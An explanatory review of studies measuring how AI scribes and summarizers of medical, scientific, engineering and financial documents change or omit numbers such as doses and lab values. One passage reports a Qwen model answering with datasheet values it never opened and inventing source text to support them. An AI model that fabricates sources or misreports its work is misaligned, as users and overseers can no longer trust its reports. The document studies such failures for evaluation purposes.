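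The test's age is a good reason not to apply its result to current products, but newer software has not eliminated the problem. Fox and colleagues found wrong doses and laboratory values in notes they collected in June and August 2026. The two studies used different consultations and methods, so they can't show how much scribes improved in between. The argument about checking concerns errors that remain in the record after a doctor has reviewed the note, which neither study measured. The Auditor General found that the Ontario program did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

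Reports from England also mainly concern drugs and diagnoses. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Another summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

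None of the cases in Stanciuc's article involves a changed dose. They do show that scribe errors reach patients, and that patients are sometimes the first to notice them. But they are individual reports, with no count of the notes that the 27 scribes in use in England produced over the same period, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur.

### What doctors report

Feedback from users has the same limitation, even when the number of visits is known. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes comments that doctors in a large American hospital system submitted through a scribe made by Abridge. Doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The researchers removed 77 comments that did not concern safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic.

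The largest group of comments, 72 (18.5%), concerned medication. They covered misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose over time, such as tapering. Dai and colleagues do not report how many of the 72 were about wrong doses.

Dividing 72 comments by 50,123 visits gives 0.14%, but this is not an error rate. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never submitted a written comment, and one submitted 151. Doctors may also correct a wrong dose without reporting it, or miss it entirely. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as evidence that problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

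The comments can still help auditors decide what to check. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and seems to come largely from one specialist who commented often. It included reports of missing telephone numbers for sleep centers, which a patient may need to book a sleep study. An audit limited to doses and laboratory results would not have covered these omissions.

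### Mishearing a number and miswriting it

An AI scribe can get a number wrong at two stages. The speech recognition software can transcribe it incorrectly, or the language model can alter a correctly transcribed number. The fix depends on the stage, since a better microphone will not stop a model from confusing a tablet's strength with the dose.

The studies above cover different stages of producing a note. Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 written transcripts, so their 1.47% excludes speech recognition errors. Fox and colleagues compared each note with the original transcript of the consultation, so their findings for Scribes B and C, which worked from audio, include errors from both speech recognition and note writing. Scribe A did not have to recognize speech, so the 6 of the 21 findings on diabetes laboratory values that it produced must have arisen when it wrote the note.

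In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon tried to separate the causes in a much larger sample, using recordings of 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States. Speech recognition software transcribed the audio, and a language model drafted a note from each transcript. The researchers compared the drafts with reference notes based on the patients' health records. For each fact missing from a draft, another language model read the transcript and chose the most likely cause.

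Garbled numbers, doses or names accounted for only 0.8% of the missing facts. In another 14.9% of cases, the fact was in the transcript but the model left it out of the note. The two largest groups of missing facts were never part of the conversation: 32.9%, including doses, were only in the patient's existing record, and 32.0% were examination findings and vital signs that nobody had said aloud. For example, a scribe cannot record the dose from "carry on with the same tablets" unless it also has access to the medication list.

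The 0.8% is the share of missing facts attributed to garbled words, including names as well as numbers, so it is not the share of numbers that the software gets wrong. The drafts contained about 46% of the facts in the reference notes, so garbled words accounted for roughly 0.4% of all reference facts (0.8% of the missing 54%). The audit did not look for incorrect numbers that a draft had added.

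The figure may also be too low, because the model that assigned the causes had only the transcript, not the audio. It could detect a garbled word that made no sense in context. But a plausible mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", would have looked normal, and the model could easily have chosen another cause. The audit was therefore most likely to miss these mishearings, which are also the hardest for a doctor to notice.

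In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues deliberately added errors to transcripts of simulated visits by replacing medical terms with similar-sounding ones, such as losartan, a blood pressure drug, with lorazepam, a sedative. With one standard prompt, the model could not fully compensate for the errors, and the share of reference facts in its notes fell from 86.7% to 80.6%. The researchers did not report separate results for numbers. Misheard numbers are probably harder to repair than names, because a reader may suspect that a sedative is wrong for a patient with high blood pressure, but a wrong dose can be as plausible as the real one.

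Doctors have noticed this kind of error too. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that a scribe's note described a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. Haque attributed the mistake to transcription and had not noticed any errors in summarizing. Some doctors now repeat important details aloud, spell out drug names, or give both the brand and generic names. Repeating a dose gives the software a second chance to transcribe it, but none of the studies here tested whether this reduces errors.

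Mishearing may be a larger problem in other settings. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations that often last about two minutes, in noisy rooms where relatives speak for the patient and people switch languages within a sentence. Software developed for quieter consultations in English may not recognize local drug names. It may also attribute a figure the patient mentioned to the doctor.

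Spoken doses can be ambiguous even when the software recognizes every word. "Two fifty milligram tablets" can mean two 50 mg tablets, for a total of 100 mg, or an unspecified number of 250 mg tablets. The speaker's pauses may make the meaning clear, but if the transcript omits them, the model has to choose between the two readings.

Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed people at four organizations that build or deploy scribes in India, but did not measure how often the scribes write a wrong dose or measurement. Each organization used its own data and evaluation methods. One interviewee said that an automatic evaluator had missed doses, drug names and spoken numbers. The researchers also surveyed 13 collections of conversations between patients and clinicians. Only one contained recordings of real consultations in India. It has 162 audio files, all from psychiatry, and is not public.

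## How often do summaries of written medical records change numbers?

Mishearing isn't possible when the source is text, so a number that differs from the record is the model's error. Researchers have tested models on discharge summaries, emergency notes, procedure reports and whole charts, but none of the studies below reports what share of the numbers in a free-text summary were wrong. The closest figure is from a different task, filling in tables, in which doctors found a wrong detail in about 0.5% of medication entries. In free-text summaries, models seem to omit facts more often than they alter them, though only one study counted both omissions and alterations of the same number.

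### Medication lists turned into tables

Schwethelm and colleagues had a recent model fill in tables from discharge summaries, with fields for each drug's strength, dose, route and frequency. This is extraction rather than summarization, because the model doesn't have to decide what to leave out. The error rates therefore can't be applied to free-text summaries, but they do show how well a recent model copies doses when it only has to copy.

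Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, filled in the medication tables. For each section, three doctors compared the entries from 171 patients' records with the original text, and two of them independently checked 50 of the 171.

| Doctors' verdict | Medications on admission (2,047 judgments) | Discharge medications (2,281 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drug missing | 11 (0.5%) | 21 (0.9%) |
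| Wrong detail, such as dose or frequency | 5 (0.2%) | 13 (0.6%) |
| Clinically altered meaning | 0 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Invented content | 1 (under 0.1%) | 7 (0.3%) |
| Ambiguous | 388 (19.0%) | 551 (24.2%) |

The error in which the model confused the calcium tablet's strength and dose falls under "clinically altered meaning". Doctors used that label four times for discharge medications and never for medications on admission. That label and the one for wrong details together account for 22 of 4,328 judgments, or 0.5%. Some of the 22 may not involve a dose, since the labels also cover fields such as the route. An error that two doctors marked counts twice.

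The ambiguous entries could raise the number of errors. Many seem to reflect different labelling habits, since one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" when the record gave no strength for a drug, while the others approved such entries. But the ambiguous entries also include the one for simethicone, where the model reduced a range to its upper figure. If only 2% of the 939 ambiguous judgments were about entries with a wrong dose, counting them would add 19 errors and nearly double the total.

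Errors also add up over a list. Excluding ambiguous entries, 97.2% of discharge medication entries were correct, but 15.2% of patients' discharge lists contained at least one error of some kind, compared with about 5% of admission lists.

The medication sections were more accurate than the past medical history and physical examination sections, both of which were 95.2% accurate. This is weak evidence that models reproduce numbers more accurately than other content, because the difference may be due to layout. Medication lists usually have a regular layout, while a medical history can take almost any form.

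Other sections contain many numbers, but their results are weak evidence of how accurately the model copied them. For test results, the model marked which lines of the record to keep, and the table stores the original wording. The 92.2% accuracy for that section therefore measures whether the model chose and classified the right passages, not whether it copied laboratory values correctly. In the physical examination section, the model had to interpret vital signs as well as copy them. Clinicians often write vital signs as a row of unlabelled numbers, and the prompt told the model to use normal ranges to identify each one. A value of 98, for example, could be a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit or an oxygen saturation in percent. Doctors found 79 wrong details among 3,715 judgments in this section, but the published table does not show how many were mislabelled vital signs.

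The test contains no dates because the hospital records behind the dataset are de-identified. Their publishers removed explicit dates and times to protect patients, so studies of such records cannot detect a changed appointment or surgery date. This gap matters because *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists confused dates, including dates in the future, as one of three main kinds of error. Another is the invention of specific values.

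### Counts and times in stroke reports

Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, came closer to testing a single number in free summaries. They used German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and removes the clot. Each report has a detailed findings section and a short concluding summary. The researchers trained the models on 1,900 reports and had them write the summary for another 100 from the findings alone. A radiology resident checked the four best models' output against the findings and consulted a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

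Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were about the side of the body or the name of the artery. Only three summaries out of 400 contained an invented time from groin puncture to the return of blood flow, and six contained an invented number of passes, or attempts to remove the clot with the catheter.

These figures make the numbers look safe, but the same study also checked separately whether each summary gave the number of passes and whether it was right:

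| Number of passes, per 100 summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | BioMistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 62 | 62 | 56 | 44 |
| Given, but not fully correct | 17 | 9 | 23 | 33 |
| Fully correct | 21 | 29 | 21 | 23 |

Across the four models, 82 of the 400 summaries gave a number of passes that was not fully correct, but the reviewers counted only six as hallucinations. The paper does not explain the difference. The reviewers may have reserved "hallucination" for counts with no basis in the report, and "not fully correct" also covers partly correct and unclear answers. The hallucination rate alone therefore leaves out most of the problems with the number of passes.

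When a summary gave the number of passes, it was fully correct 53% of the time, compared with 61% for the artery and 75% for the side. Only additional information, such as complications, was fully correct less often, at 40%. But the findings did not always state the number of passes, so a model sometimes had to count them from the description of the procedure, which is harder than copying "5 mg" from a medication list.

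Gemma gave the number of passes in 18 more summaries than Llama did, but this amounted to only two more correct counts and 16 more incorrect ones. Gemma would score higher on completeness, although leaving out a count may be safer than giving a wrong one.

The models may also have learned to omit information, because they were trained to imitate the doctors' summaries, which were sometimes incomplete. All four models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to save memory. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a large current model would make the same mistakes.

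### GPT-4 and its predecessors

Two older studies tested larger models, and both found few altered numbers. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on the same 100 visits. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the clinician's note. They counted a statement as inaccurate if it contradicted the note, and as a hallucination if the note contained no such information.

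| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |

A changed dose or laboratory value would count as an inaccuracy. The reviewers recorded ten inaccuracies for GPT-4. The published categories include follow-up plans, examination findings, imaging and social history, but not doses or laboratory values. The closest case involved a drug but not an amount. The patient had a prescription for acetaminophen (paracetamol) but never received it in the emergency department.

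Some of the omissions were measurements. Reviewers noted that results for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, were missing, as was a repeat check of oxygen saturation. One summary left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. An emergency physician judged that this omission could cause permanent harm, and only two other GPT-4 errors were rated as severe or worse. High eye pressure can destroy sight within days, so the next doctor needs the measurement.

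The hallucination rate would be lower in a hospital. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in a blank left by de-identification, such as a missing diagnosis, and a hospital's own records do not have these blanks.

The patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied suggest a large difference between models. Llama 2 wrote 40 of the 100 summaries and GPT-4 wrote the other 60, all from the records of the same 20 patients. Llama 2 produced every error labelled as an unsupported number, medication or time, and every contradicted fact. However, 23 of GPT-4's 31 hallucinations were labelled "unsupported word", a catch-all that can include a number in a longer passage. With only 20 patients, GPT-4's lack of labelled numerical errors could also be luck.

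Training data also made a difference. The annotators found nine unsupported medication statements in 20 summaries by a version of Llama 2 trained on doctors' unedited texts, and one in 20 summaries by a version trained on the same texts after the researchers had removed unsupported content.

### Chart summaries and newer models

Chart-review tools summarize several notes at once, which gives them more chances to leave out a number. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback from ten physicians who tried such a tool on recent patient records in 2024. The tool came from Epic, a large supplier of record software, and used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The physicians commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and found 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinated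 or erroneous information.

Kahl and colleagues did not count comments about doses or laboratory values. In the one clinically serious error they describe, a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) was "severe" in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Cardiologists assign these grades largely from measurements, so a wrong grade can misrepresent a measurement even in a summary that contains no numbers.

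Physicians commented on what they noticed and did not systematically compare each summary with the chart, so the counts are not error rates. Some information was missing from the summaries because it never reached the model. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), including its own output, and 27 comments concerned limits of this kind. One physician reported that the tool had summarized only two notes. Newer models can read far longer records, so this problem should be less common now.

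Longer inputs have not ended omissions, however. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays from the doctors' notes. A program then ranked sentences from the notes that seemed important but had no counterpart in the summary, and two clinicians judged the top ten for each stay. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians agreed on at least one omission.

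That result probably overstates agreement about what belongs in a summary. Of the 250 candidates, 141 were accepted by at least one clinician, but only 71 were accepted by both. The clinicians also saw a language model's explanation of each candidate's context, and the researchers did not include unimportant sentences to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

A more basic limit is that the method can detect a missing drug but not a missing dose when the summary names the drug. Lin and colleagues flagged a sentence in the notes only if it supported nothing in the summary. If the notes recorded "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" and the summary mentioned only that the patient took metoprolol, the program would not flag the sentence, because it supports that statement.

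A dose should count as omitted only if the next reader needs it, because doctors often leave out numbers when they summarize, and a checker that flagged each one would be useless. When the researchers compared 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes with summaries by doctors, a language model classified 30.5% of the sentences as related to something in the summary but containing a value, time or other detail that the summary left out. It classified only 5.9% as fully represented.

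*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares a model's summaries with those of doctors. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's summaries scored lower for completeness and about the same for correctness. The two clinicians who reviewed each summary both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. The median correctness score was the maximum of 5 for both, but a wrong dose in a few summaries would not change that median.

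### Are doses dropped more often than changed?

In every study that allows a comparison, omissions outnumber direct alterations, but the studies count different things.

| Study | What was counted | Left out | Altered or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 | Summaries with any such error | 47% | 10% inaccurate, 42% hallucinated |
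| Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4 without examples | Facts per summary | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Kahl and colleagues, GPT-4 | Physicians' comments | 46 | 5 |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Medication entries | 32 whole drugs | 22 altered, 8 invented |
| Eminovic and colleagues, four small models | Number of passes in 400 summaries | 224 | 82 |

Only the last row tracks a single number, and that number is not a dose. The medication entries come closer to measuring dose errors, but the 32 omissions are drugs left out entirely. If the model kept a drug, doctors would label the entry as having a wrong detail whether the model left the dose blank or changed it, so the published counts don't distinguish missing doses from changed ones.

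Summaries of written records probably drop doses more often than they change them, but this has not been established. The two rates also depend on each other, because a summary that leaves out most doses has few left to get wrong. GPT-4 condensed emergency notes of about 800 words into about 235. In summaries that short, a low count of altered doses could mean that the doses were copied accurately or that few were included. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count the doses in the source, the doses a reader needs, and the doses in the summary.

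An omission can be as harmful as an inaccuracy. In the emergency study, the physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the averages were almost the same for omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70). The harm from an omission depends largely on whether the reader can notice it. A careful reader who sees a drug listed without a dose will look it up, but can't tell from the summary that a change of dose was left out.

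*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes how two models handled a physician's discharge instructions, which told a patient to take a lower dose of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and to replace atenolol with metoprolol. One model left out every medication change. Its text contained no wrong number, but a patient who relied on it would keep taking the old dose of amlodipine. The other model, trained with more detailed instructions, mentioned the new metoprolol but not that the patient should stop atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, and a patient who took them together could get roughly twice the intended effect.

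## How often are numbers wrong in summaries of trials, research papers and technical reports?

Only one of the studies below graded the numbers in free-text summaries of clinical trials. Judging by its scores, between 35% and 71% of the graded summaries had at least a minor numerical problem, but there were only 51 summaries, all graded by one person. For research papers, there are examples of errors but no error rate. Studies of technical documents mostly test extraction, in which a model fills in fields instead of writing prose. Recent models rarely miscopy a clearly specified value, but they make more mistakes when they have to work out which sample, condition or period a value belongs to.

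### Clinical trials summarized for three audiences

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Most were cancer trials, and the rest concerned mental health or type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote separate summaries of each trial for clinicians, patients and payers (the organizations that decide which treatments to cover), for a total of 1,800. The prompt set a length of 150 to 200 words and included instructions to use only information from the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling the gap.

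One annotator graded 51 pairs of records and summaries from 1 to 3. A 3 meant the summary was fully faithful, a 2 that it had a small imprecision or omission that would not seriously mislead, and a 1 that it had a clear violation, such as a fabricated result. The average grade for "factual accuracy", which covers numerical results such as effect sizes, percentages and p-values, was 2.29.

That average could come from very different sets of summaries. A perfect set would average 3, so the 51 summaries lost about 36 points in total (51 × 0.71). If each flawed summary lost one point, 36 of the 51 (71%) had a minor numerical problem and none had a serious one. If each lost two points, 18 (35%) contained a clear error and the other 33 were perfect. The score also doesn't show what share of the numbers were wrong, because summaries with one wrong percentage or five could both receive a 1.

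Unsupported claims had the lowest average of the six grades, 1.55, so numbers were not the weakest area. The reporting of statistical significance and confidence intervals averaged 2.73, so the models seem to have conveyed whether a result was significant more reliably than the result itself. Only one annotator graded the summaries, so it is unclear whether another person would have graded them similarly.

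The automatic scores cover all 1,800 summaries but add almost nothing to the evidence on numerical accuracy. They do not isolate numbers, and they correlated only weakly with the annotator's overall grades (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all with the grades for unsupported claims. Williams produced the scores by using a small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to compare every sentence with the trial record. The average probability of support was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

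Williams also tried adding abstracts of related journal articles to the prompt. This raised the average support score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is statistically significant, but with 1,800 pairs of summaries even a tiny difference can be. Nobody graded the numbers in the new summaries. The abstracts could introduce numerical errors, since a journal article may report a later follow-up than the registry does. Williams instructed the models to use the abstracts only as background, but did not test whether figures from them appeared in the summaries.

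### Research papers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters found the models' summaries less faithful on average than summaries by people, across material ranging from science news to European law. The ratings do not separate numerical errors from other kinds.

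The numerical examples come from a small case study. Liu and colleagues gave each model the text of their own unpublished paper, which no model could have seen in training. They asked for an abstract of 100 to 200 words that did not change the precision or meaning of any quantity. The five abstracts contained eight errors, with at least one in each.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the paper used "eight metrics" to analyze language, when it used seven. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was largest on one particular fact-checking method, at "0.08 to 0.13". The paper gives a single range, 0.04 to 0.13, for all four methods together, and the 0.08 comes from a comparison of vocabulary. Qwen's mistake is harder to detect because a search for the digits would find both figures in the paper.

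Liu and colleagues list a third error under misattributed metrics, but it also involves a number. Claude correctly gave 0.7 as the minimum agreement between annotators, but attached it to Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha. That makes three numerical errors in five abstracts of the same paper, too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

The only per-number error rate comes from AI systems that run experiments and then write papers about them. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), raters checked 618 numbers in five finished papers and found one wrong (0.16%), a p-value that could not be reproduced from the results. With a single error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. These systems were reporting their own results, whereas a model summarizing someone else's paper must first find the right figure among many. The raters found more errors in claims than in numbers, typically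 where a paper extended a result to methods or settings that the study had not tested.

### Why tables are harder

A table separates a value from its unit, its period and the thing measured, which a sentence such as "revenue rose to $4.2 million in 2025" keeps together. Suppose a company's results appear under the caption "in thousands of dollars, except per-share amounts", with columns for 2025 and 2024, and the revenue row reads "4,210" and "3,980". The model has to combine each cell with its row, column and caption, and it can make a mistake at each step.

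| What the model must use | Correct reading | Error if the model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Column header | 2025 revenue was $4.21 million | 2025 revenue was $3.98 million |
| Scale word in the caption | $4.21 million | $4,210, a thousand times too low |
| Exception in the caption | Earnings of $1.12 per share | Earnings of $1,120 per share |
| Brackets around "(310)" | A loss of $310,000 | A profit of $310,000 |
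| Footnote | Revenue excluding a business the company sold | Revenue of the whole company |

Clinical tables pose the same problems. A column headed "n (%)" may contain "12 (8)", meaning that 12 patients, or 8%, had a side effect. A summary that gives 12% has the number from the correct cell but the wrong unit.

In *Advanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Parameter Extraction from Documents Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked a model for the voltage at which a particular transistor starts to conduct. Manufacturers' datasheets, which specify a component's performance and limits, often list minimum, typical and maximum values side by side. The model misread the column headers and gave the wrong value. An engineer who designs a circuit around the typical voltage may find that some of the transistors never switch on.

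The layout can also be lost before the model reads the document, when software converts a PDF into text or images. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) compared two ways of supplying safety data sheets, which list a chemical's hazards and exposure limits. Converting the PDF to structured text gave more accurate results than having the model interpret the original pages, by nine percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, four for GPT-4o and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models are now old, and newer ones may handle page images better.

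Even when a model reads a table correctly, the text may contradict it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the prose of research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then had language models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, although some may have quoted it to object. A summary that repeats such a number matches one part of its source and contradicts another, so the safest summary reports the conflict, as with the misprinted paracetamol dose.

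### Datasheets, safety sheets and materials papers

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested models on datasheets at the chipmaker Infineon. An answer counted as correct only if the value, the unit and the operating conditions all matched. The test used 37 values from datasheets for four components, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each got all of them right. They also repeated 25 of the values three times without a mistake. The researchers chose the values by hand, so the result does not give an error rate for a whole datasheet. Even if the sample had been random, 37 correct answers out of 37 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

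A model can give a correct value without reading the document. During development, a version of Qwen gave correct values from datasheets it had not opened, and invented source text to go with them. A setting that forced its output into a fixed format had accidentally blocked the tools it needed to open the files. The datasheets are public, so the model may have learned the values in training. For a new component, or a revised datasheet with a changed limit, the same system could give an invented or outdated number that looks equally well sourced.

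Ye and Lin then deliberately gave Claude and GPT-5.1 either empty results or the wrong datasheet. In 100 runs, the models answered only eight times, and none of the answers was right. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. In one, Claude copied a row about a motor driver when asked about the operating temperature of a light sensor.

Failure to find the right passage seems to have caused most of the errors in older systems too. Chen and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek-V2.5 and ERNIE 4.0, on 60 datasheets, and the models extracted between 60% and 65% of values correctly. They then restricted the search to the datasheet for the right component, refined the search over several rounds, and gave priority to sections such as "Electrical Characteristics". Accuracy with the same models rose to between 94% and 97%. Better searching would not have helped so much if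 the models had mainly been miscopying digits.

Scores were lower for safety data sheets. The best set-up that Grill and colleagues tested got 84% of fields right, across ten sheets with 235 fields each. The fields include first-aid instructions and hazard symbols as well as concentrations and exposure limits, and the study gives no separate score for the numerical ones. The same set-up missed 14% of the fields it should have filled in, so many of the failures were omissions.

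In materials science, a model can copy a number correctly but get its unit or other details wrong. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 records that a model extracted from polymer papers. The value and the unit were each right in 113 records (94.2%), the material sample in all 120, and the property in 109, but only 101 records (84.2%) were right in every part. The errors included missing units, lost ranges and badly copied limits. Checking values alone would have found only 7 of the 19 faulty records.

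Part of the difficulty is how researchers report numbers. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) classified how papers report the band gap, an energy that determines how a semiconductor behaves. Of 225 labels for the type of value, 81 (36%) marked something other than a single fixed number, such as an approximation, a range or a limit. Many sentences also gave several materials or values, and 70 of the records required information from more than one sentence.

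In *LitXBench*, Chong and Colindres (2026) tested models on 1,426 measurements from 19 papers about metal alloys. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted measurements that are correct with the share of the papers' measurements that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.74 on measurements when it had to reconstruct each paper's experiments in full. Scores reached 0.95 when the task was only to extract individual measurements. One paper described two alloys with the same composition pressed at different pressures. A model that identifies materials by composition alone would treat the two as one material, and could give one alloy's strength as the other's.

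Models sometimes calculate a number where they should only copy one. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) analyzes 40 errors. Five came from a model applying a theoretical formula to get a value that the source paper did not report. Another ten were omissions, mostly of values that the source paper gave only indirectly and the model would have had to calculate, such as a strength "1200 MPa higher" than that of another sample.

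Models also make errors when they read numbers from graphs. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), a model extracted data from 30 papers, with accuracy above 90% for most of them. The exceptions were mainly papers where it had to read values from a figure.

Researchers who write systematic reviews extract numbers from many papers into one large table, where a whole row can end up beside the wrong study. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in such a table and asked a model to check it. The model missed two swapped columns and several swapped rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. The test does not show how often a model makes these errors when it extracts the data itself.

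None of these studies covers technical standards or maintenance manuals. The results for datasheets may not apply to them, since a torque setting or inspection interval in a manual can depend on the machine's model, serial number and age.

### Financial reports

The largest test of summaries that combine text and tables uses financial reports. In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) used more than 10,000 English-language reports, averaging about 35,000 tokens, and a set of shorter Chinese texts. They were interested in summaries that contain a correct number and a plausible explanation but connect the two incorrectly.

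One report contained a table in which a company's net interest income was $51.4 million before credit losses and $62.2 million after them. Income rose by $10.8 million because the company had reduced the amount it set aside for bad loans. The text of the report, however, mentioned "credit loss provisions of $10.8 million", which sounds like a cost, and one system repeated this phrase in its summary. The number is correct and the wording matches the text, but a reader who took the phrase literally would subtract the amount and get $40.6 million, which is $21.6 million too low.

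LOOMSUM, Zhou and colleagues' proposed system, is designed to prevent this by connecting numbers to their explanations before writing the summary. A language model first breaks the text and tables into short claims, keeping the headers, unit and reporting period with each claim from a table. It then links the figures to the passages that explain them, merges duplicates, plans the order and writes the summary. In this example, it correctly described the $10.8 million as a benefit that raised income from $51.4 million to $62.2 million.

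Zhou and colleagues measured such errors by splitting each summary into claims and having a language model rate every claim on up to three scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale | What it measures | Application to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric grounding | Whether the value, unit, period and thing measured match the source | Is $10.8 million the right amount for credit losses in 2020? |
| Analysis support | Whether the source supports the trend, comparison or explanation | Did net interest income increase? |
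| Relation consistency | Whether the source connects the number with that explanation | Did the $10.8 million cause the increase? |

Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that contains only a number receives its numeric score. A claim that combines a number with an explanation receives the lowest of its scores for the number, the explanation and the connection between them. For example, if those ratings are 5, 5 and 2, the converted scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the claim scores 0.25. An average would be 0.75, which would largely hide the low rating for the connection.

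On reports about revenue and expenses, LOOMSUM scored 74 out of 100 for numbers, 72 for explanations and 69 for connections. On reports about cash and debt, it scored 82, 80 and 77. These scores are averages of ratings, so they don't show that 18% to 26% of the numbers were wrong. TextRank, an older method that copies whole sentences from the source and so cannot change a digit, scored only 63 and 66 overall on the same reports. A copied sentence may lose points because its period or subject was stated in the sentence before, or because the model that rated it made a mistake.

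LOOMSUM's improvement over other methods was also small. Zhou and colleagues gave it examples of good summaries to imitate. When they gave the same examples to a system that only retrieved relevant passages, LOOMSUM scored one point higher overall on the first set of reports and two points higher on the second. All these systems used GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, so the results don't show how well the strongest models summarize financial reports.

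The metric agreed only moderately with human ratings, with correlations of 0.52 for numbers and 0.63 for connections, but only 0.31 for explanations. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, and all three gave the same rating to about 70% of the numerical claims.

Summaries outside finance can also misinterpret numbers that they reproduce correctly. Suppose 45% of patients improved on a drug and 30% on a placebo, but the trial report attributes much of the difference to patients who dropped out. A summary that credits the whole difference to the drug would be wrong, even though both percentages are correct. Zhou and colleagues think such errors may also occur in medical and scientific documents, but they tested only financial ones, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often they occur there.

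Entries in financial tables also often have to add up, which allows a check that many clinical and engineering documents lack. If a summary changed the $10.8 million to $18.0 million, a program could detect that $51.4 million plus $18.0 million does not equal $62.2 million. A patient's weight, potassium level and drug dose don't add up to a total, so a program would have to compare each of them with the source.

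## Why do models change numbers when the source is in front of them?

A system can give a wrong number because its search missed the right one, but models also change numbers that are in their input, and better search will not prevent that. The likely causes include answers the model learned in training, the way tokenizers split numbers into pieces, and fine-tuning on texts full of numbers. Most of the experiments test question answering or arithmetic rather than summaries, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in summaries than of how often it does.

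### Where a RAG system can lose a number

Suppose a pharmacist asks a RAG system for the maximum daily dose of a drug in a patient with reduced kidney function. The system has already split its documents into short passages, and it can lose the correct dose at any step between then and the final answer.

The search may return the wrong passage. Two editions of a guideline can be almost identical except for the dose, so a search based on wording can easily return the old one. A passage about children, or about another form of the drug, will also match most of the question. Failures like these seem to have caused most of the errors in the older datasheet systems described earlier.

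Dividing a document into passages can also separate a table's rows from its header. The second passage might then contain the row "30–59 | 500 mg | 1,000 mg" without the column labels for kidney function, single dose and daily maximum. The model has to guess which dose is which, and either reading looks plausible.

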